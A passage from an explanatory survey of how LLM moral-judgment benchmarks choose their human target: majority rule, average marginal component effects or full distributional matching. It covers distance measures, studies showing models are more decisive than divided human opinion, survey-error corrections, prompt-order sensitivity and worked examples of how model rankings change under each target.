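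Halpern and colleagues also report a welfare argument for maximal lotteries. It assumes that people are more likely to choose the better of two responses when the difference in benefit to them is larger, and *η* measures how sharply their choices respond to that difference. When *η* is large, the best possible average benefit can, in the worst case, be at least about *η* times what standard reward learning achieves. For a maximal lottery, the worst-case ratio is only about *η*/2, and no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a lower ratio. So a rule based on majority margins can sometimes protect people's interests better than the Borda rule, even though it does not measure how strongly they feel.

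However, a maximal lottery would solve only some of the problems with using majority rule as the target for moral benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks use dilemmas with two options, where majority preferences can't form a cycle. If 51% of people would spare the passengers, the maximal lottery spares them every time, as majority rule does. The other 49% would affect the score only if the target preserved the 51–49 split.

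## Matching the full distribution of judgments

Distributional matching scores a model by how closely its answer probabilities match the share of people who gave each answer. Each person's answer counts equally toward the target, whether or not it is the majority answer.

The idea comes from research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that can represent people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a model to do this. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is, and distributional matching tests this property. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*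 (2026) uses nearly the same definition, but requires only that the model's answers "roughly correspond" to the population's.

Matching the full distribution requires choosing a population, and Sorensen and colleagues note that the right choice is unclear for a general-purpose chatbot. It also requires many human answers to each question. This target is more demanding than the AMCE, because a model that matches the share of people giving each answer also matches the AMCE on the same dilemmas, while a model can match the AMCE without matching every share.

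### Distances from a 60–40 split

Suppose again that 60% of people would spare the three younger passengers and 40% the three elderly pedestrians. Let *p* be the human share for the passengers (0.6) and *q* the model's probability of sparing them. There are several common ways to measure the gap:

- **Absolute difference** is |*p* − *q*|.
- **Jensen–Shannon distance** compares both distributions with their midpoint, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2. It is the square root of *H*(*m*) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*), where *H*(*x*) = −*x* ln *x* − (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*) is the entropy, which is highest for an even split.
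- **Cross-entropy** is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). It measures how badly the model's probabilities predict the answer of a randomly chosen person.
- **Wasserstein distance** is the least probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move.

| Model spares the passengers | Absolute difference | Jensen–Shannon distance | Cross-entropy |
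|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.85 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | infinite |

The absolute difference penalizes every extra percentage point equally. The Jensen–Shannon distance penalizes errors toward certainty slightly more. Cross-entropy gives a model that predicts 50% almost the same score as a perfect one, but it heavily penalizes a model that puts nearly all its probability on an answer many people reject. A benchmark that uses cross-entropy has to replace probabilities of zero with a small number, and the number chosen can largely determine the score. In this dilemma, replacing zero with 1% gives a cross-entropy of about 1.85, while replacing it with 0.01% gives about 3.7.

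Cross-entropy is also above zero for a perfect match when people disagree, because nobody can reliably predict a randomly chosen person's answer. Subtracting this minimum gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure.

With two answers, the Wasserstein distance equals the absolute difference. It becomes useful when there are three or more answers and they have an order. Suppose people can also answer "no preference", which lies between the other two answers, but nobody does. Model A always spares the passengers. Model B spares them 60% of the time and has no preference otherwise. Both models put 40% of their probability on the wrong answer, but Model A's 40% must move two steps to match the human answers, while Model B's must move only one. Their Wasserstein distances are therefore 0.8 and 0.4, and the penalty is largest for answers at the wrong end of the scale.

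These measures, like the Euclidean distance between AMCEs, include no extra credit for matching the direction of the human preference. A model that spares the passengers 40% of the time scores at least as well as one that spares them 80% of the time.

### What counts as the model's distribution?

Researchers can find a model's probabilities in three ways, which may give very different results:

- **Sampled answers:** they ask the same question many times and count the answers.
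- **Token probabilities:** a language model writes in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the answer is "1" or "2", researchers can read off the probabilities of those two tokens.
- **Stated estimate:** they ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer.

If a model answers with a single token at a temperature of 1, the distribution of its sampled answers will approach its token probabilities as the number of samples grows. The two can differ at other temperatures, or if the model reasons before it answers. A model's stated estimate of how people would answer measures its predictions about people rather than its own choices, so a model that always spares the passengers could still correctly state that 40% of people would not.

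Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed how much the method matters. They asked models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women had answered questions about politics, culture and books. They scored the models by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the group's share for each answer.

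GPT-4 scored 0.229 with stated estimates and 0.550 with token probabilities, where lower is better. Giving every answer the same probability, which requires no knowledge of the group, scored 0.363, so GPT-4 beat this baseline with stated estimates but not with token probabilities. When asked to write out 30 simulated answers in a row, GPT-4 scored 0.278. Meister and colleagues call the difference between this score and the one for stated estimates a "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

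Much of the error in the token probabilities came from overconfidence. Rescaling them with a different temperature improved GPT-4's score from 0.550 to 0.273. In a simpler test, models often failed to give "heads" the right token probability even when the prompt stated the coin's bias. These models are now old, but the problem with the method remains, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated estimates for this reason.

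### Models are more decisive than people

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) applied distributional matching to real moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. To reduce the chance that models had memorized the discussions, they had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2% of posts that it no longer linked to the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma.

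Ten models gave as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had. The share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for the Claude models. Pooling answers from all the models reduced the gap to 22 points.

Models' judgments were close to people's when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the pool. In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) noted that even the best models often settled on one verdict in these cases, usually "acceptable".

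Part of this pattern is arithmetic. A model that always gives the majority's verdict misses by 5 points when people split 95 to 5, but by 45 points when they split 55 to 45. The widening gap is good evidence that models are too decisive to match divided opinion, but it does not show that they understand contested dilemmas less well than clear-cut ones.

Models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. All the human judgments came from one English-speaking forum, so other populations might divide differently in both their verdicts and their reasons.

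A study of everyday advice found the same decisiveness in more models. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) told 25 models to commit to one course of action in each of 2,262 scenarios about traits such as empathy and impulsiveness. Ten people also judged each scenario. When people were evenly divided, on average over 91% of a model's repeated answers recommended the same action. Agreement never fell below 83%, even when the researchers took one answer from each of ten models. Someone who asks several chatbots about such a scenario may therefore still hear only one side.

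Training may be part of the cause. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions, often with RLHF. Sorensen and colleagues found that this tuning usually moved models' answers further from human distributions. On one set of survey questions, the Jensen–Shannon distance from American opinion rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for a Llama 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 for a Gemma model. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models match human answers better on questions where people disagree, while instruction-tuned models do better where people agree.

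### Disagreement and indecision

In a forced choice, a 50–50 split can occur because people firmly disagree or because they are indifferent. Researchers can distinguish these cases by adding an option such as flipping a coin.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on both disagreement and indecision. Respondents chose which of two patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, should receive a kidney. Each model answered the same 14 questions as the respondents, 60 times each. With no coin-flip option, 17.3% of human answers went against the more common choice, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of model answers, depending on the model.

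Consistent models did not always agree with people. The models generally shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, favored patients with fewer dependents.

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of a coin flip, people used it in most scenarios, but models rarely did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

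Fine-tuning (further training) on 3,960 decisions, some of them coin flips, by 132 people made four open models much more indecisive, but often in the wrong cases. Over 60% of the models' indecisive answers came where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been indecisive. A model can therefore come closer to people's overall rate of indecision without learning which dilemmas they find difficult.

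### High agreement can hide overconfidence

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas where one of the two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill". They used three measures to compare the models with 132 people on 20 of these dilemmas.

The agreement score used three classes of dilemma: those where more than 60% of answers favored breaking the rule, those where fewer than 40% did, and the ambiguous ones in between. The score is the share of dilemmas for which people's answers and the model's fell in the same class. The other two measures were the average absolute difference and cross-entropy.

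| Model | Agreement (higher is better) | Absolute difference (lower is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.273 | 2.801 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 1.789 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.45 | 0.261 | 0.762 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.30 | 0.252 | 0.743 |

A different model ranks first on each measure. GPT-4o mini has the highest agreement of all 22 models but ranks only 17th on cross-entropy, because it is often nearly certain when people are divided. In 60% of the dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of people favored breaking the rule. The newer GPT and Claude models fell within that range in at most 20% of the dilemmas.

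However, a good cross-entropy does not show that a model's answers vary for the same reasons as people's. Llama 2 7B has the best cross-entropy but ties for the worst agreement, and Sauter and Schirmer attribute its apparent indecision to noise. If they used natural logarithms, as the size of the figures suggests, a model that split every dilemma 50–50 would score 0.69 and beat all 22 models. The sample is also small, and GPT-4o mini leads DeepSeek-V3 in agreement by only one dilemma.

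They also tested whether models change their answers as people do when the details of a dilemma change. People shifted most when the victim was a relative or someone else close, moving an average of 12 points toward breaking the rule. Most models responded more to an explicit statement of the good consequences. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably shift in the same cases as people, so a model's score for matching the shares of human answers on one fixed list of dilemmas may not predict how it handles slightly different ones.

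### Uncertainty within and between dilemmas

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) used token probabilities to measure the uncertainty of 32 open models on Moral Machine dilemmas. Confidence varied more between models than between moral attributes. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are nearly evenly divided on whether the car should swerve, while most models were about equally confident on both.

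Their method splits the total entropy of a model's answers into conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains once we know the dilemma, and mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on the dilemma. For example, one model might give each side a 50% chance in every dilemma about age, while another is certain to spare the young in half of the dilemmas and the old in the rest. Both spare the young half of the time overall, so they have the same total entropy, but it is all conditional entropy for the first model and all mutual information for the second.

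Kwon and colleagues then added randomness to the models' internal calculations with dropout, which sets a random 5% or 10% of attention weights to zero. These weights control how much each part of the text influences the others. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human AMCEs. The distance for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.703 to 0.550.

The score compares average effects, not the shares in each dilemma. Conditional entropy hardly changed, and nearly all of the increase was in mutual information. On average, the models were about as certain as before within each dilemma, but their answers varied more from one dilemma to another. The results therefore do not show that less confident models match divided opinion better, or that dropout helped the models reproduce disagreement about any particular case.

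### Can developers make answers more varied?

Russo and colleagues found a more direct way to reproduce disagreement. Before each answer, they gave the model a short list of weighted values, drawn at random from those people had cited on similar topics. One answer might emphasize honesty and the next might emphasize family harmony. This method cut the average gap from 22 points to 8. Where people disagreed most, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. On 300 new dilemmas, the average gap fell from 24 points to 11.

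The 5-point figure is surprisingly low, because even a model with exactly the right probability would miss by about 7 points on average if we sampled 32 answers to an evenly divided dilemma. Still, the improvement on new dilemmas suggests that the method works beyond the cases used to develop it.

Another option is to reward variety during training. In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) expected this to help with moral reasoning, because a dilemma can have several defensible answers. They tested it on MoReBench, a benchmark that grades a model's reasoning against checklists written by people. They compared FlowRL, which trains a model to produce a range of high-scoring answers, with four methods that train a model to get the highest possible score.

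The best score-maximizing method, DAPO, always beat FlowRL. On the benchmark's real-world dilemmas, DAPO scored 0.67 to FlowRL's 0.60 with one base model and 0.69 to 0.61 with another. FlowRL beat two of the other methods in every comparison, so seeking variety was not clearly harmful, but it had no general advantage. In the examples Zhang and colleagues plotted, high-scoring answers to moral dilemmas were more alike than high-scoring solutions to mathematics problems.

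These results matter to developers who want a model to reason well by a checklist's standards, but they are little evidence of how well a model matches public opinion. FlowRL is also called a "distribution-matching" method, but its target distribution makes answers with higher checklist scores more likely and does not use the share of people who hold each view. If two opposite recommendations both deserve a score of 0.8, a model that always gives one of them averages 0.8, as does a model that alternates, so the benchmark cannot penalize a model for leaving out half of the population's views.

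### Should a model choose victims at random?

Distributional matching has disturbing implications as a rule for action. A car that followed it would spare the passengers in 60% of crashes like the one above and the pedestrians in the other 40%. Whether someone lived would depend on a random draw, so identical crashes could end differently with no reason to justify the difference.

A model that perfectly matched the distribution would also reproduce unpopular and harmful views. If 1% of people approved of a cruel act, it would choose that act one time in a hundred. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. They also accept that randomness is undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control. Kwon and colleagues warn that sampling at random could be risky in high-stakes dilemmas, even if it improves alignment scores.

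Randomizing would also satisfy fewer people. If the car always spared the passengers, 60% of people would agree with each decision, but if it spared them 60% of the time to match the split in opinion, an average of only 52% would agree (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

One argument for randomizing is that it gives minorities a proportional say, just as following a randomly chosen person's views would. Random choice can also be fair to the potential victims when it gives them equal chances, as with the coin flip that some respondents in the kidney study wanted. But a 60–40 lottery gives one group better odds of survival because more people favor it, which is hard to defend as equal treatment.

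Supporters of distributional matching can reply that it measures how well a model represents opinion, not how the model should act. Taubenfeld and colleagues call their comparison a diagnostic tool and say they do not want assistants to draw advice at random from the range of public opinion. They worry that a model that always takes the same side of a contested question pushes millions of users in the same direction. Dickerson and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare one model's repeated answers with a crowd's, since a single deployed system may make recommendations in many cases. And if researchers want a model to simulate a population, for example to try out a survey, matching the distribution is the goal.

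This reply works well for benchmarks that score a model's stated estimates of what people think. A model could always spare the passengers, tell users that about 40% of people would disagree, and still score perfectly. The reply is less convincing for benchmarks that count sampled choices, as both of these studies do. When people are divided, a model that always gives the same answer can improve its score only by becoming less consistent. If we do not want that, we should not treat a large gap as a fault that training should fix.

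A model's stated estimate of how people's judgments split shows only what the model knows about people. A model could report every split correctly and still act against a 99% majority, so a benchmark of stated estimates would need a separate test of what the model chooses.

A model can also convey disagreement among people by giving users a range of reasonable views in one answer, rather than choosing one view at random. Russo and colleagues built such answers by combining several value profiles, then asked 100 people to compare them with ordinary answers. Participants rated the combined answers as distinctly more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons.

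## Unstable answers from people and from models

Distributional matching treats a 60–40 split in people's answers as 60% holding one view and 40% holding the other, but the same split can occur when nobody has a settled view and people choose partly at random.

Suppose 60% of people would always spare the passengers and 40% would always spare the pedestrians. Everyone would give the same answer if we asked again. Suppose instead that every person spares the passengers with a probability of 60%. The split is still 60–40, but only 52% of people would give the same answer twice (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). We cannot distinguish these populations from one round of answers, so we have to ask the same people the same question again.

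### How often people repeat their own answers

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026), Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues reran eight published conjoint experiments from political science with new respondents. After five choices, respondents saw the first pair of profiles again, with left and right swapped. On average, 77% chose the same profile both times, with individual experiments ranging from 73.0% to 80.7%. Guessing would give 50%. None of the 9,472 people in the team's surveys reported noticing the repetition.

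In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) found almost the same rate. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents changed their answer when asked the same question again. Better question wording did not reliably reduce this figure. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions, rather than to badly written questions or a lack of real opinions.

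People answer simpler questions more consistently. When Clayton and colleagues repeated a survey after a week, respondents made the same choice between candidates 79.5% of the time, but gave the same answers to direct questions about party and policy 87% to 97% of the time. This is another reason to ask people directly which level of an attribute they prefer.

### How mistakes distort the target

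Clayton and colleagues assume that each respondent prefers one of the two options but gives the opposite answer with probability *τ*. Respondents repeat themselves if they report their preference both times or get it wrong both times, so the repeat rate is:

(1 − *τ*)² + *τ*² = 1 − 2*τ*(1 − *τ*)

A repeat rate of 77% implies that *τ* is about 13%.

If a share *ρ* of people prefer an option, the share who choose it is:

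*ρ*(1 − *τ*) + (1 − *ρ*)*τ* = *ρ*(1 − 2*τ*) + *τ*

Suppose 75% of people prefer to spare the young and each answer has a 20% chance, *τ*, of being flipped. Then 60% of all answers come from people who prefer the young and say so, and another 5% come from people who prefer the old but choose the young by mistake. The observed share is 65%. To recover the true share, we subtract *τ* from the observed share and divide by 1 − 2*τ*, which gives (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 75%.

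An AMCE is the difference between two such shares. The added *τ* cancels out, so mistakes multiply the AMCE by 1 − 2*τ*, and they do the same to a head-to-head contrast. In this example, a true contrast of 0.50 shrinks to 0.30, and dividing by 0.60 restores it. The division also magnifies random error, so corrected estimates are less precise.

Here is the same correction applied to three populations that all split 60–40:

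| | Everyone has a firm view | Typical conjoint respondents | Everyone wavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who repeat their answer | 100% | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of a flipped answer | 0% | 13% | 40% |
| Corrected share preferring the passengers | 60% | 64% | 100% |
| Corrected head-to-head contrast | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Mistakes in people's answers make majorities narrower, but they don't change which option has the majority if everyone has the same chance of error and that chance is below 50%. Small panels get narrower majorities wrong more often. If 75% of people prefer an option, a panel of three will vote against it 16% of the time. This rises to 28% if mistakes reduce the share to 65%.

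Distributional matching requires a model to reproduce people's mistakes along with their preferences. If everyone preferred to spare the passengers but 13% of answers were flipped by mistake, the target would be 87–13, and a model that always spared the passengers would lose points.

Mistakes in answers can shrink AMCEs, which makes people's preferences look weaker than they are. If the Moral Machine's visitors made mistakes at the typical rate, their true age effect would be about 0.67 rather than 0.49. Their effects for species and number would rise from about 0.6 to about 0.8. Such mistakes could therefore explain much of why GPT-4 looked more extreme than people on these attributes in the 2024 comparison.

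Researchers can estimate *τ* by repeating one question at the end of a survey. For older data, Clayton and colleagues compare pairs of questions that the same respondent answered, measure how agreement between the answers rises as the questions become more alike, and extrapolate to identical questions. In all eight experiments, the extrapolated rate was close to the rate they measured directly.

### When the correction can mislead

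The correction uses a single error rate, but people may make more mistakes on some dilemmas than on others. Clayton and colleagues found no systematic variation across 48 pairs of profiles. But in an experiment in Jenke and King's supplementary appendix, people changed their answers more often when two candidates were more alike. Even when the candidates differed on all six attributes, about 20% of people changed their answer. If moral dilemmas follow this pattern, a single rate will correct too much in easy cases, such as many lives against one, and too little in close ones.

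Error rates also vary between people. Clayton and colleagues often found lower reliability among younger, male and non-white respondents, so they recommend estimating reliability separately for each group. Suppose Group A's true age effect is 0.40 and Group B's is 0.30, but 20% of A's answers are flipped and only 5% of B's. The observed effects are 0.24 and 0.27, so A appears to have the weaker preference. When Clayton and colleagues corrected 1,870 differences between groups' AMCEs, 82% grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed sign.

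This could affect comparisons between countries in the Moral Machine, but it can't explain all the differences. A higher error rate would weaken all nine of a country's effects in the same proportion, so it would not make a country weak on age and strong on number.

More fundamentally, the correction assumes people have a definite preference to report. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that it should not be used if people report their preferences accurately but those preferences fluctuate, which they think is unlikely in typical surveys. Such fluctuation seems more plausible for moral dilemmas, where someone may see merit in both sides and weigh them differently at different times.

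They also consider people who lean 60% toward an option and therefore choose it 60% of the time. For these people, the correction recovers the direction in which they lean, so the corrected share for the wavering population is 100%, although everyone in it is almost evenly torn. Treating that figure as unanimous support for the passengers would be a mistake if we want the target to reflect how difficult people find the choice.

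Some people may have no preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's answers. In two datasets of human feedback on AI responses, they found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

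Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency was biased in a particular direction, which the simple correction cannot fix. Independent, equally likely mistakes would instead tend to cancel out and leave most majorities unchanged. If some groups are less consistent than others, excluding inconsistent annotators will also make those who remain less representative of the population.

### Why a model's answers vary

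When a model spares the passengers 60% of the time, the variation can come from random sampling, the wording of the prompt or the order of the options. A model can therefore match a split between two groups of people for reasons unrelated to moral disagreement.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested how much these details matter in the Moral Machine. They first reproduced Takemoto's 2023 results for Llama 2 almost exactly, then found a flaw in the generated dilemmas. In about three-quarters of the dilemmas about age, the first answer corresponded to the same age group. A model that always gave the first answer would have shown an age effect of about 0.5 in one direction or the other, even if it ignored age.

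Oh and Demberg generated new dilemmas that balanced the two positions. In these dilemmas, many attributes had near-zero effects on the choices of two versions of the OLMo model, which chose "Case 2" at least 95% of the time. Larger models still had preferences, but these often differed substantially from those Takemoto reported. Any other study that used the original generator without balancing the positions would have the same problem.

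They then put the balanced dilemmas to four models in 16 formats with the same moral content. Some formats swapped the two outcomes, replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", or changed the punctuation.

| Model | Average share of answers changed, "Case" labels | Average share changed, "(A)" and "(B)" labels | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
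| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

As a check, Oh and Demberg asked the models to choose between killing people and sparing them. Llama 3.1 70B was right almost every time in most formats, so it could follow the instructions. They conclude that it failed on the dilemmas because it could not reason about competing moral values.

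That conclusion is convincing for the smallest models, which often chose a label regardless of the content, but less so for Llama 3.1 70B. When Oh and Demberg swapped the two outcomes but kept the "Case" labels, that model changed 19% of its answers. People change about 23% of theirs when they see the same conjoint question with the sides swapped. The low figure for all 16 formats is also weaker evidence of instability than it looks, because someone with a 13% chance of error each time would give 16 identical answers only about 10% of the time.

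People and models may still be unstable for different reasons. If people's mistakes are random, they largely cancel out when we compare many answers, but a model's preference for a label or position cancels out only if the test is balanced. All four models are also old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

### Do models rank moral wrongs consistently?

A newer study tested whether models' choices fit any ranking. If a model judges cruelty worse than cheating and cheating worse than disloyalty, it should also judge cruelty worse than disloyalty. A model that violates this property, called transitivity, contradicts itself, unlike people in a Condorcet cycle, who can each be consistent.

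In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act was described in one sentence and represented one of seven kinds of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restrictions on liberty, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity. Each model compared all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model.

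The five models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all without reasoning. Wasson and colleagues read each model's token probabilities for "1" and "2", so random sampling played no part in the results. They applied three tests to each of the 60 sets:

- **Weak utility:** a single ranking exists, and the model favors the higher-ranked wrong in every pair with a probability of at least 50%. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
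- **High certainty:** the same, but with a probability of at least 90%. Only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.
- **Random utility:** the probabilities could come from drawing one of several consistent rankings at random for each choice. Thirteen sets passed.

Passing the weakest test in 60% of sets is much better than chance. The 21 pairs have about 2.1 million possible patterns of winners, and only 0.24% of them fit a ranking.

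The third test is the most relevant to distributional matching. A population in which everyone has a consistent ranking would always pass it, even if they all disagreed. The model failed it in 47 of the 60 sets, so its probabilities in those sets could not be the vote shares of any such population.

Reversing the order of the two acts changed the ranking, or the particular contradictions, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but ranked it second from last when the order was reversed.

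A preference for whichever act is listed first, or second, might explain such reversals. If the pairs listed the wrongs in a fixed order, a model that always chose the first act would produce a consistent ranking, and reversing the pairs would reverse the ranking. Passing a transitivity test therefore does not show that a model is weighing moral values, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge. Models that reason before answering might do better.

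### How averaging can create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues next averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair. On these averages, four of the five models passed both the weak utility and random utility tests, and their rankings were nearly identical. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did in an earlier human study. Gemini passed the random utility test after failing it in all 12 individual sets.

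Wasson and colleagues say that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones. Their detailed results confirm this for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is the same as its ranking at the fourth level of severity, in both orders.

An invented example shows how averaging can create a ranking from contradictory choices:

| How often the model makes this judgment | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
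|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty is worse than cheating | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Cheating is worse than disloyalty | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Cruelty is worse than disloyalty | 10% | 100% | 55% |

In Set 1, the model usually judges cruelty worse than cheating, cheating worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than cruelty. Set 2 contains the opposite cycle. But the averages rank cruelty first, cheating second and disloyalty third.

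This happens because opposite answers cancel out and pull the averages toward 50%, where the random utility test is easy to pass. With three options, any probabilities between one-third and two-thirds pass. Averaging sets of probabilities that all pass this test can never produce a failure, so it can only make a model look more consistent. On the weak utility test, averaging can also destroy an existing ranking.

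Some averaging is useful, although Wasson and colleagues call the averaged ranking an artifact. Combining both orders removes a simple preference for one position, which is why Oh and Demberg recommend balanced tests. The shared ranking may also reflect how serious the examples were, since human raters judged the physical harms worse than the acts of disloyalty at every level. The average could therefore reveal a real tendency, even though the models do not reliably apply it as a rule in individual cases.

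AMCEs have the same limitation. They give each attribute one number, and numbers can always be put in order, so a list of nine AMCEs looks like a set of moral priorities even if the model's choices are contradictory. For example, suppose two models each answer every dilemma about age in both orders:

- Model A spares the young in three-quarters of the dilemmas and the old in the rest, whatever the order.
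- Model B always spares the young when they come first, and spares them in half of the dilemmas when they come second.

Both models spare the young 75% of the time and have an age effect of 0.50. But Model A never changes its answer when the order changes, while Model B changes its answer in half of the dilemmas. A benchmark could show this difference by reporting both a model's AMCEs and how often its answers stay the same when the order changes.

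### Do judgments of single acts predict judgments of people?

Even if a model's preferences on separate moral questions are stable, they may not show how it combines them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested this with ten models and 29,134 choices. The models first chose the morally better of two people who had each done one act. The researchers used these choices to give 229 acts Elo ratings, a chess scoring system in which an act's rating rises when it wins a comparison. The researchers then rated 160 imaginary people who had each done two acts.

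The sum of the two acts' ratings explained an average of 73% of the variation in the ratings of people. But the models gave extra weight to extreme virtue. They rated people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong 35 points higher, on average, than people with two minor virtues, although the acts' ratings added up to almost the same total. In the study's guidelines, saving a stranger from a burning building is an extreme virtue, punching a friend in an argument is a minor wrong, and returning a lost wallet is a minor virtue. Under the usual Elo formula, a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons.

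The effect was small but appeared in all ten models. A benchmark that measures each moral consideration separately, as a list of AMCEs does, would miss it. However, Elo ratings share a weakness with AMCEs because they put every act in a single ranking even if the underlying choices form cycles.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 25 people to judge five pairs of this kind. All ten models favored the same person in each pair, but only 62.4% of the human choices agreed with them. Each participant judged each pair only once, so we can't tell whether people firmly disagreed or would have changed their answers if asked again.

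## How the choice of target changes which model looks better aligned

Even if people and models never changed their answers, the same models could still rank differently under the three targets. As an example, we can score four invented models against the five respondents who ranked young pedestrians (YP), old pedestrians (OP), young passengers (YC) and old passengers (OC).

- **Model X** ranks the groups as respondents 1–3 do: YP, OP, YC, OC.
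- **Model Z** also puts pedestrians first but prefers the old to the young: OP, YP, OC, YC.
- **Model U** flips a coin every time.
- **Model W** leans toward one side in each dilemma but is never certain.

The table shows how often the respondents and the models spare the first group named.

| Dilemma | People | X | Z | U | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YP against OP | 60% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 45% |
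| YC against OC | 60% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 45% |
| YP against YC | 60% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| OP against OC | 60% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| YP against OC | 60% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 65% |
| OP against YC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

### Scoring the four models

The respondents' AMCEs are −1/15 for being young and +4/15 for being a pedestrian. In Model X's choices, the two young groups win four of their six matchups and the two old groups win two, so its AMCE for being young is 4/6 − 2/6, or 1/3. Pedestrians win five of six and passengers win one, so its AMCE for being a pedestrian is 5/6 − 1/6, or 2/3. Both figures are 0.4 above the respondents', so the Euclidean distance between the two sets of AMCEs is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.566.

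We can measure distributional matching by the average absolute difference between the model's shares and people's. Model W is off by 15, 15, 10, 10, 5 and 25 percentage points in the six dilemmas, an average of 13.3 points, or 0.133.

For the majority target, we count how many of the six dilemmas a model can expect to answer as the majority does.

| Model | AMCE distance (lower is better) | Expected agreement with the majority, out of 6 | Average gap in shares (lower is better) |
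|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.566 | 6 | 0.333 |
| Z | 0.481 | 4 | 0.400 |
| U | 0.275 | 3 | 0.167 |
| W | 0 | 3.7 | 0.133 |

From best to worst, the models rank W, U, Z, X by AMCE distance. They rank X, Z, W, U by agreement with the majority and W, U, X, Z by the gap in shares. Model X gives the majority's answer every time but has the worst AMCE distance. Model Z has a smaller AMCE distance than X because it prefers the old, as the average does, even though three of the five respondents prefer the young. The coin flip beats both X and Z on two of the three targets. W and U are the only pair in the same order on all three targets.

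A model that copied the human shares perfectly would have no gap and no AMCE distance, but its sampled answers would agree with the majority in only four of the six dilemmas on average (5 × 0.6 + 1). That ties it with Model Z, which reverses the majority's preference on age. If the benchmark counted only each model's more likely answer, the perfect copy would score 6 and Model W would score 4. The ranking under the majority target can therefore depend on whether a benchmark counts sampled answers or each model's more likely one.

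### What matching one target guarantees about the others

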